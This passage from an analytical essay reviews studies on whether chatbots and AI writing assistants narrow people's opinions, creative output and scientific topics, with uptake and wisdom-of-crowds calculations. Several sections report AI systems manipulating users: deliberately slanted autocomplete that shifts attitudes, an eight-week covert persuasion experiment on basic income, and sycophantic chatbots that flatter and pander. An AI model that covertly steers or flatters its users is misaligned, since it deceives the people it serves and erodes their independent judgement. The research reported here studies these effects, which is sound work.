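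Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work to more contentious issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. In two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. This happened even among people who didn't accept the suggested text.

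Most participants noticed neither the slant nor the change in their own views. Warning some participants beforehand that the assistant might be biased, and telling others afterwards, made little difference. The suggestions had more effect when they appeared during writing than when people read them as fixed text.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. People who write alone search their memory for something to say, but with an assistant they spend more of their effort judging and developing the ideas it suggests. Someone who rejects a suggestion about the deterrent effect of executions has still spent time thinking about deterrence rather than, say, wrongful convictions.

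The researchers biased the assistants deliberately, so these experiments measure what a biased assistant could do, not what today's products do. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model in wide use could sway a whole population's position on a policy. That would shift the average opinion without necessarily narrowing the spread of opinions.

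### Chatbots with no persuasive aim

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information or help with writing and documents, rather than an argument. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these uses account for 89.5% of the messages that users send on political subjects. In the experiments closest to this kind of use, researchers give people information and then check whether their opinions have changed.

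In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some summaries came from Wikipedia and others from GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. Participants then answered related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the views they expressed from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

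People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and people who read GPT-4o's text averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Nobody had asked the model to lean either way. The effect is small, and the team didn't test how long it lasted. Daniel Karell, the senior author, says in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) that the effect "could compound" in people who often go to chatbots for facts.

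Other participants read summaries that the researchers had deliberately slanted, and these results are more informative about the spread of opinion. The liberal version moved liberals 0.21 points to the left, moderates 0.18 and conservatives 0.19, so the spread stayed about the same. The conservative version moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right and had no detectable effect on anyone else, so if anything it widened the gap. If all readers moved the same fraction of the way towards a text's position, those who started closest to it would move least, and neither version produced that pattern. Conservatives started further from the liberal version but seem to have given it less weight, so they moved about as far as liberals did.

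*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares chatbots with search engines, the tool they most often replace. It reports a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election, in which 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote. The institute then ran trials in which 2,858 people researched immigration, climate change, criminal justice or vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbots increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones almost exactly as much as search engines did, even when the chatbots were instructed to be more persuasive.

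People who research the same facts should come to agree about them more, and on this evidence a chatbot increases agreement no more than a search engine does. But the trials used only claims that were either true or false, so we can learn little from them about questions of value.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether chatbots' views spread to users. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted for about ten minutes with one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to treat the models as discussion partners.

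About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, but the standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. People who had talked about travel didn't differ significantly from the rest on this measure (p = 0.07), so the chatbots may not have caused the rise, but there is no sign that opinions converged. If the standard deviation was about 3 at the start and all the participants had moved a fifth of the way towards the same answer, it would have dropped by 0.6, a change that would have been hard to miss in a study of this size.

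The proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. This meant the chats could be compared with discussions between people. On average, opinions moved in similar directions in both. But the polls on general political issues reduced the standard deviation by 0.13 and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chats did not change the gap between the parties. So in this comparison, both formats shifted average opinion similarly, but only talking to other people made opinions more alike.

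The chats may have failed to narrow the spread of opinion because the chatbots adapted to each user. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) supports this explanation. People debated a motion with an ordinary chatbot, and their opinions changed by only 0.12 points more than those of people who read fixed statements, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The distance between user and chatbot shrank in most cases, but usually the chatbot's position shifted more than the user's. In the uptake model, *s* was high and *w* was low, and either is enough to preserve the spread.

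Flattery can also push people apart. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. Participants who got affirming answers became less inclined to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot was willing to disagree. If both people in a quarrel consult a flattering chatbot, they will presumably end up further apart. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal, cites a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and co-authors in which flattering models made people's attitudes more extreme.

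A chatbot with no assigned opinion can still influence users' views. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that people's opinions shifted in voice conversations even when the model had no instruction to persuade, while a control group gave almost the same answers before and after.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a similar result for values. The researchers asked 200 Americans to write advice on real dilemmas contributed by advice seekers. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. Others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations.

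Afterwards, people who had talked to any of the three models gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than people who had read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost vanished by the next task, which nobody did with AI. The three groups that had used a model shifted in nearly the same direction, but the researchers detected no convergence among the people within them, in either values or advice. With about 50 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect.

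### The *Financial Times* analysis

The best-known claim that chatbots narrow opinion comes from *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a column by the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch published in the *Financial Times* on 28 March 2026. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), his analysis drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. He found that every chatbot tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. This held on average even when the chatbot knew the user's politics.

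The users, however, were language models. Burn-Murdoch gave half of them opinions based on the survey data and had them discuss politics with the chatbots. He then calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the starting position plus 20% of the chatbot's answer, according to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026).

Burn-Murdoch's calculation is the uptake equation with *w* set at 0.2 in advance. It assumes that users move towards the chatbot's answer, which no one measured, so any answer less extreme than a user's own view must pull that user inwards. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% has no basis in the *Science* paper Burn-Murdoch cites for it, by Hackenburg and colleagues. This is a little unfair to the number, because if the people who disagreed in that study started at 25 on average and heard a case for 100, their shift of 15.2 points is an uptake of about 20%. But the objection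 is right about the conditions, since the models in the study were instructed to persuade and the chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's test weren't.

The analysis measures the position of the answers, so it is evidence for the second premise. It conflicts with the finding in *AI Pandering* that chatbots moved towards their users' views, and moved most for the most extreme characters. The two findings can be at least partly reconciled, because a chatbot that moves halfway towards a hardliner's view has moved a long way but still gives an answer nearer the centre than that view.

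Even if the 20% were correct, the result would be far from a singularity. A blogger who writes as From Arse to Elbow, in *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), pointed out that the distribution in Burn-Murdoch's charts stays polarised after the nudge. The arithmetic agrees. Camps at 20 and 80 that both hear 50 end up at 26 and 74, which is still two camps. The blogger concludes that the evidence points to fringe opinions losing ground more than to everyone thinking alike. (Whether it's good for people to move towards expert opinion is a separate question.)

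### Less hostility, same opinions

"Polarisation" in these studies often refers to feelings rather than positions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, measured both. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue that mattered to them and write down their position on it. Each person then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

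People who talked to an agreeable opponent became less hostile than those who talked to an agreeable member of their own party. The gap in their warmth towards the two parties fell by about 11%, and they saw the parties as about 19% less divided on the issue. A chatbot from their own side that disagreed with them also reduced hostility, mainly by making them feel cooler towards their own party.

Participants' own positions on the issue didn't measurably change in any group, including those in which the chatbot disagreed. More than four weeks later, 1,627 of them answered again, and all but one of the effects had disappeared.

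This corresponds to a *w* close to zero in the uptake model. Hruschka and Appel, by contrast, found that chatbots moderated people's most polarised views by arguing against them. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues' participants had just committed themselves in writing on a subject they had chosen, and their conversations were short. A headline that AI reduces polarisation can be accurate even when the spread of opinion hasn't changed.

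### Twelve weeks with real users

Every experiment described so far presented participants with a topic. In daily life people choose what to talk about, and the only large experiment to allow this found a far smaller effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which tested covert persuasion about a universal basic income, followed participants for twelve weeks, eight of them after the persuasion began. For comparison, some participants who had used an ordinary version of the chatbot throughout had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

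The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert hints. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points in the direction argued, and the hints by about one.

One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had picked a topic that touches on jobs, money and AI, and partway through they added economic news and suggested questions to the site to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. Other issues would have given the chatbot even fewer openings, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

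But rarity accounts for only a small part of the gap. Among users with whom the chatbot did argue its side, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and users whose habits led to more than twice as many such conversations weren't any more persuaded. The hints were also weak. Sentences mentioning basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. A more forceful chatbot would have been easier to spot. Even this chatbot's users rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less keen to keep using it.

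The worry about homogenisation has more to do with chatbots whose ordinary answers lean one way than with hidden instructions about one policy. Such a chatbot doesn't need to steer the conversation, because the lean appears whenever somebody asks. The same study included a small test of this in the four weeks before the main experiment. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a mild slant has a noticeable effect once people are discussing the subject.

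How often conversations turn to politics is known for one product. In the last week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote, according to company figures that the study cites. The first figure isn't negligible for a service with millions of users, but it covers all political subjects together, and the spread of opinion on any one question depends on how many people ask about it.

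### From shifts to uptake, and from uptake to spread

Uptake is the shift in a person's view divided by the distance between their starting point and the chatbot's answer. Most of these studies don't report that distance, but it can't be greater than the distance to the end of the scale. Dividing the shift by the distance to the end therefore gives the lowest uptake that fits the result, for a given starting point.

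| | Shift | Assumed start → end of scale | Lowest uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted writing assistant (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | 0.5 points | 3 → 5 | 25% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, people who disagreed (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 15.2 points | 25 → 100 | 20% |
| One open argument about basic income | 0.49 points | 4 → 1 | 16% |
| Ordinary AI summary instead of Wikipedia (Shu and colleagues) | 0.10 points | 3.47 → 5 | 7% |
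| Eight weeks of covert hints | 0.05 points | 4 → 1 | 2% |

These figures are rough. For example, if the AI-written history summaries were at 4 rather than 5, the uptake would be 19% rather than 7%. But such corrections would not remove the wide spread between the figures, all of which are below the one third typical of advice on factual estimates. Uptake was much closer to one third in a laboratory task with no political content. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and they switched their answer on 32.7% of the trials in which an AI disagreed with them.

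If users move 20% of the way towards a chatbot's view, the spread of their opinions narrows by 20% only if everyone hears the same answer and moves by the same proportion. There is little evidence that this happens. Hewitt and colleagues measured the standard deviation of political opinion and found no fall. Rahman and colleagues found no convergence in values, and Kim and colleagues found that positions did not become less extreme. Walter, and Hruschka and Appel, did find less polarised positions, but with chatbots designed to contradict people or draw them to the middle. The main results on writing assistants, history summaries and persuasion are differences between averages, which do not measure spread.

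The basic-income experiment falls in between, because its chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought. Ordinary chatbots don't contradict every user, but in this experiment, if all the users were equally easy to persuade, the open conversation would have reduced the standard deviation of opinions by between a quarter and a little over a third, depending on how opinions were distributed at the start.

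As with the feed experiments, the researchers who ran the other studies could check their existing data for a change in the spread of opinions.

Repetition is harder to deal with. Suppose a conversation moves people a share *w* of the way to the answer, and a share *r* of their total movement survives until the next conversation. If they keep having such conversations, their position just after each one settles at

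w / (1 − r(1 − w))

of the distance from their original opinion to the answer. With *w* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.4, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month, one persuasive conversation a month levels off at 29% of the distance and drops back to 12% before the next. If the fading happens at a steady rate, a weekly conversation would hold people at around half. An ordinary chatbot with an uptake of 5% would get them about a fifth of the way with weekly conversations and 8% with monthly ones.

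So the effect could compound, but only for someone who keeps returning to the same question, and few people do. The basic-income study found no gradual build-up across seven weekly surveys, although the subject came up in only two or three of the average user's conversations. The formula also assumes that a shift in opinion fades at the same rate no matter how often it is renewed. Repetition might make the shift last longer, in which case the formula would understate the effect.

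Only long studies of real users can show whether people take on the views of chatbots, and there are hardly any. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, but they studied loneliness and dependence, not opinions. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on chatbot users over time, notes that much of the field data belongs to the companies that run the chatbots. A research proposal on whether AI use makes people more conservative or more progressive describes roughly the right experiment. It would follow people for six months and compare unrestricted use with a version set up to give balanced perspectives. The experiment is designed to test which way attitudes shift, but it would also need to measure how far apart participants' attitudes end up.

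## Whether groups that use AI produce a narrower range of ideas

Experiments on creative work measure how varied a whole group's output is, which most studies of persuasion do not. Many find that people who get ideas from a chatbot produce work that readers rate more highly but that is more like everyone else's. If this holds generally, individuals have little reason to stop using the chatbot, because they can see their own work improve but not the group's range narrow.

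### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known example, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third wrote unaided. The rest could request three-sentence story ideas from GPT-4, with some limited to one idea and others to five, and 88% of them requested at least one. They could read the ideas but not copy and paste them.

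Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. Stories by writers who could request five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided ones for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable they were). Access to one idea raised the scores less, by 5.4% and 3.7%. The benefit went mainly to writers who had scored poorly on a word test of creativity beforehand.

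Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from AI and by 0.72 when they could get up to five. The most and least typical of the unaided stories were 8.1 points apart, so each increase is about a tenth of that range.

The stories could seem more novel even as they became more alike, because each reader saw only six of them and presumably judged their novelty against everything else they had read. A plot that GPT-4 had also suggested to other writers could still seem fresh. If most published fiction started from GPT-4's suggestions, readers would start to recognise the plots, and the advantage in novelty might disappear.

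The results also allow a rough estimate of uptake. Unaided stories had an average similarity of 82.9 to a GPT-4 idea on the same topic, and stories by writers who could request one idea averaged 4.3 points higher. The squared distance between two embeddings is proportional to 100 minus their similarity, so it was about a quarter smaller for the writers who could request an idea. In the uptake model, this distance shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)², so *w* is about 13%. A modest pull towards the AI's ideas was therefore enough to make the group's stories measurably more alike.

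The writers couldn't write their own prompts. GPT-4 received the same prompt for everyone with the same topic, so its ideas weren't tailored to the individual writer. Someone who asked for a jungle story about a disgraced botanist would probably get a plot that few others would get, so ordinary use might homogenise stories less than this experiment suggests.

### Who supplies the idea

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes two other experiments with similar results. In one, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each had more ideas, but their ideas were more like one another's because the model had suggested similar things to all of them. In the other, Padmakumar and He compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a base model, or with a model tuned on human feedback. Only the tuned model made the essays more alike, mainly through the text it supplied, while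 the words people typed themselves stayed about as varied as before.

It may therefore matter a lot which part of the work people hand over. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested this on 644 people. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 native languages between them. Everyone wrote and explained metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through the most boring class they had ever taken. Some worked alone, some first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, and the rest thought of their own metaphor before GPT-4o suggested ways to explain it.

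The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the others in its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests only explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

When GPT-4o suggested the metaphors, everyone's ideas became more alike, and the extra variety that non-native speakers had contributed almost disappeared. When it suggested only explanations, the metaphors stayed nearly as varied as they were without AI. But the explanations became more alike, which the researchers found once they included them in the comparison.

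Raters found the metaphors more apt when GPT-4o had suggested ideas, and they also found native speakers' metaphors more novel. The gains in novelty were largest among the weakest metaphors. On average, non-native speakers gained nothing measurable from help with explanations alone, so they had no obvious reason to choose that method, even though it kept the group's ideas varied. Dong and Yakura also cite research in which people kept more of their original ideas if they thought independently before turning to a model.

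### An experiment in which AI added variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing AI examples made a group's ideas more varied. In the experiment, 844 volunteers from 48 countries suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, they ranked example ideas by creativity. The control group saw the six most recent answers from earlier participants, with each new answer replacing the oldest. In the other groups, either a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, and were sometimes labelled as such. Each chain of answers restarted after 20 people.

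In the control group, answers grew more alike. The typical distance between them, multiplied by 100, shrank by 0.39 per round, or about 7 points over a full chain. In the groups that saw many AI ideas, this distance rose by 0.14 to 0.18 per round, and answers were more varied overall. Seeing only a few AI ideas made little or no difference. Neither amount made individual answers more creative, as scored by a model trained on human ratings.

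This is compatible with the story experiment because the two studies had different control groups. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw no one else's ideas, whereas the control group of Ashkinaze and colleagues saw one another's. People who borrow ideas from each other can converge without AI.

In the uptake model, the effect of AI suggestions on the variety of a group's ideas depends heavily on what people would have done without them. Suppose ideas are points on a line, and each person moves a share *w* of the way towards a suggestion unrelated to their own idea. If people would otherwise have worked alone, AI suggestions increase the group's variance only if the suggestions' variance is more than (2 − w)/w times that of people's own ideas, which is five times when *w* is one third. If they would otherwise have borrowed from a random person, the suggestions only have to be more varied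 than people's own ideas. In a chain, where neighbours see nearly the same examples, even less variety might be enough.

Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment saw ChatGPT's ideas but didn't ask it for anything. The researchers suggest that working with a chatbot may reduce the variety of people's ideas, while only seeing its ideas may increase it. They think far more people see AI-written text than produce it, so the second effect could matter more. But the experiment used an early ChatGPT model and a task that took a couple of minutes.

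### Style, perspective and reasoning

Sourati and colleagues argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that language models are narrowing style, perspective and reasoning. Their argument extends well beyond creative work, but the evidence for the three claims is uneven.

| Claim | Evidence involving people | Evidence from models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Writing styles converge | Style is becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing | Texts become more alike when models rewrite them, and model-written admission essays resemble one another |
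| Perspectives converge | Slanted writing assistants shift their users' opinions | Models' answers to questionnaires about values vary less than people's |
| Ways of reasoning converge | People who get AI help produce more similar stories and ideas | Models cluster around "ideal" answers to estimation tasks |

The claim about style has the best support. Polished writing reveals less about its author, which protects privacy but could also hide useful information. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease, for example, may start leaving out small words such as "the" and "are", and a chatbot would put them back.

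One of the main pieces of evidence is a test in which GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values and morality 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures and were closest to those of people in rich Western societies. But if one person filled in the same questionnaire 1,000 times, those answers would also vary less than the answers of 1,000 people. Asking a model to play a role doesn't reliably make its answers more representative. For example, when researchers asked a model for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, its answer began with a remark that the person might not be able to see the border.

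To show that people adopt models' views, Sourati and colleagues rely largely on the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with deliberately biased writing assistants.

The claim about reasoning is the weakest. In one test, GPT-4o took four times as long to learn a classification rule with exceptions when it reasoned step by step. This shows a drawback of one technique but is not evidence about users. The experiments with people are about stories and brainstorming, apart from a study of brain activity that found less engagement in people who wrote with a model. Engagement is closer to a measure of effort than of variety. None of these experiments shows that people who use chatbots come to reason alike, and the paper lists the long-term effects on reasoning as an open question.

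In Grimmett's article about the paper, Sourati adds that people who don't use chatbots will feel pressure to think and speak like those who do. This is plausible, but the closest thing to a test of second-hand influence is an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which such influence increased the variety of ideas.

### AI and the range of scientific topics

Published research can help show whether the same pattern occurs outside the laboratory. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

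The team measured the range of topics in each batch of papers by calculating embeddings and finding how far the most distant paper lay from the centre. By this measure, papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range than papers that didn't. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than those that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many researchers work on the same popular problems without building on one another's results.

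The 2026 *Nature* study's title is stronger than its evidence. The study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, and only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Even if those papers cover a narrow range of ideas, they narrow the field as a whole only if scientists write them instead of more unusual work. Hao and colleagues also accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Most of the AI in their data was not a chatbot, either. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in data. Chatbots can narrow a group's ideas by suggesting the same things to everyone, whereas these methods seem to do so by drawing scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

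That explanation implies that an AI system could widen research by supplying data where it was scarce, and AlphaFold seems to have done so. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which biologists otherwise work out through slow experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug development has not shown a similar increase so far.

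*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) distinguishes using AI as a research method, which may expand what scientists can discover, from using language models to search, frame and write, which may standardise it. The best evidence on language models comes from *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it shrank steadily, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

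Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to cover a much narrower range of topics after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about licences, data and authors' roles. Comparing whole texts can make papers that share a format look as if they share a subject. Language models did affect vocabulary, with 796 of the 14,484 common words tested becoming significantly more frequent after 2022. So far, scientists' wording has changed more than their choice of topics.

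That could change if AI systems start choosing the topics. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas from recent papers. They told the agents to be original, but the ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.4 produced the narrowest range. But no scientist selected or reworked any of these ideas, and according to one theory, whether AI narrows or widens thought depends on that step.

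### The theory that AI also creates variety

Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes that AI only homogenises. In this theory, AI acts as a "prism" that compresses variety, but it can also help specialists who have difficulty understanding each other's vocabulary. A language model can restate their work in common terms, which loses some variety within each field but makes it easier to carry ideas between fields. For instance, a city planner might ask a chatbot to explain fungal networks as if they were a transit system, and get ideas about backup routes.

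In the theory, innovation depends on the product of three factors: how well the model translates between fields, how much mental effort it saves, and how critically the user selects and reworks its output. If users accept whatever the model produces, the third factor is zero and the theory predicts no innovation. Ghafouri cites experiments in which creative work passed along a chain lost novelty when only AI was involved and gained it when people and AI worked together. Simulations by Johansen and Baumann also fit the theory, with AI agents adding variety to uniform surroundings and reducing it in varied ones.

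The other experiments only partly support the theory. Dong and Yakura confirm that the person's contribution matters, but in their main comparison AI help at best left variety roughly unchanged, whereas the theory predicts that it can rise. Variety did rise in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, but participants had only looked at AI ideas, ranked them and then written their own, while Ghafouri expects gains from people who question and rework the output much more actively. Neither experiment had participants carry ideas between fields, which is how the theory predicts the gain should arise.

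Ghafouri's measure of global variance is also a problem, because it counts new links between ideas, and these could easily increase while people's thinking became more alike. In the statistical sense, the total variance of a population's ideas equals the average variance within fields plus the variance between the fields' averages. If planners learn to think a little like biologists, and biologists like planners, the variance between fields shrinks as well. So the theory may be right about innovation but offer little reassurance to anyone worried about a narrowing range of opinion.

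### From similar stories to similar beliefs

Most of these experiments measure what people hand in, which may differ from what they believe. A writer can use a chatbot's plot in a story without changing their opinions. In Padmakumar and He's study, the essays converged mostly in text that the participants hadn't written, so the convergence may not reflect the participants' own views.

Some effects persist after people stop using the tool. Ghafouri describes experiments by Kumar and co-authors in which people who had brainstormed with ChatGPT later had fewer ideas without it, and expressed them in more similar ways. Essays that take a position also bear more directly on belief than stories do, since the experiments with slanted writing assistants showed that people's opinions can follow what they write. But Hewitt and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues directly measured the spread of opinions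 or values after conversations with ordinary chatbots, and found no convergence. These direct measurements are stronger evidence than an inference from short stories.

Creative tasks may still be a fair guide to questions on which people have no opinion yet, such as a newly proposed tax, because someone inventing a metaphor also starts without an answer. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking people about an unfamiliar policy, letting some of them consult a chatbot first, and comparing the variety of views in the two groups.

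Such an experiment should record people's reasons as well as their positions, because reasons are closer to what the creative studies measure. People could disagree about the tax as much as before while everyone on each side gave the same two or three arguments, and an ordinary poll would not detect that change.

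## When a narrower range of opinion does harm

The fifth premise is that the narrowing does serious harm. We start with questions that have numerical answers, because for these we can calculate what a group loses when its members come to think alike.

### The error of the crowd

Suppose several people estimate a quantity and we take the average of their guesses as the crowd's answer. Then

crowd's squared error = average squared error of individuals − variance of the guesses

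*Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) calls this Page's diversity prediction theorem, after the social scientist Scott Page. The theorem is pure algebra, so it holds for any set of numbers.

Let the true value be 100. Four people first guess on their own, then all consult the same system, which says 110, and guess again:

| | Guesses | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
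|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70, 90, 110, 130 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| After consulting the system | 108, 110, 110, 112 | 102 | 2 | 100 |

The two people at the extremes are now much closer to the truth, and the two in the middle are still 10 away. Nobody's estimate has got worse, and the average squared error has fallen by four fifths. But the crowd's average, which was exactly right, is now 10 too high. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) gives the identity in a form that explains this: the change in average individual squared error equals the change in the crowd's squared error plus the change in variance. Here that is −398 = 100 − 498, so the whole improvement came from people's estimates moving closer together.

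Whether this is a loss depends on what people do with their guesses. If each of the four is choosing their own dose of medicine, only their individual errors matter, and the system has helped them a lot. If they sit on a committee that averages their guesses, the system has done harm. Elections and markets also combine many judgements into one result, though not by simple averaging.

More diversity doesn't necessarily produce less error, though people often read the identity that way. Suppose the person who guessed 130 had guessed 170. The variance rises from 500 to 1,400, but the average individual squared error rises from 500 to 1,500, and the crowd is 10 too high even though no machine influenced it. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which diversity more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. The identity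 guarantees only that the crowd does at least as well as its average member, measured by squared error. It doesn't imply that the crowd beats most of its members, as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out. Variety helps when people's errors cancel out, and the shared system does damage in the guessing example because its error can't cancel.

People can lose this benefit without any software. When they learn each other's estimates, they tend to move towards the most common ones, so a crowd that initially leaned the wrong way clusters more tightly around the wrong answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that this clustering can look like agreement while being far from the truth. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the experimental findings as conflicting, since social influence has improved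 estimates in some studies and caused herding in others.

The shape of the network may explain some of the conflict. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes research in which opinions narrowed towards the truth in decentralised networks and away from it in centralised ones. The most accurate people were the least willing to change their minds, so in a decentralised network everyone else gradually moved towards them. In a centralised network, the person at the centre had too much influence, whether or not they were right. If everybody consults the same chatbot, the network is about as centralised as it can be, so the chatbot's accuracy matters more than that of any human adviser.

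### How much a shared adviser shrinks a crowd

The same reasoning gives a way to count how many opinions a crowd is really worth. Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate, their errors average out to zero over many questions, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The average of their answers is then as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, which most people would regard as weak, 1,000 judges count as about 10. A million judges would also count as about 10, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*.

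A shared adviser creates this kind of correlation. In the uptake model, each person's new error is 1 − *w* times their own old error plus *w* times the adviser's. Averaging over a large crowd mostly cancels the independent errors but leaves the adviser's part, which is the same for everyone. For 1,000 people with an uptake of one third, the table shows how many independent, unaided people would be as accurate as the whole crowd.

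| | People's own errors are independent | People's own errors already have a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 1,000 | 10 |
| System as accurate as one person | 9 | 6 |
| System typically half as far off as one person | 35 | 14 |

If people start out independent, a shared adviser makes the crowd much less accurate, even when the adviser is twice as accurate as they are. But real people read the same newspapers and went to similar schools, so the right-hand column is more realistic. There, the better system makes both the crowd and its members more accurate, because the system's errors differ from those people already share. An uptake of 5% is closer to what the experiments suggest for political questions and ordinary chatbots. At that level, even the worse system would improve the crowd's result slightly, from 10 to 11.

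So a chatbot can easily improve a crowd that was never very independent. The fear of homogenisation tends to assume the left-hand column.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Similar problems arise when organisations share an algorithm. This is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that every farmer grows. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without a rare shock of this kind, and even when the shared algorithm is better than the alternatives.

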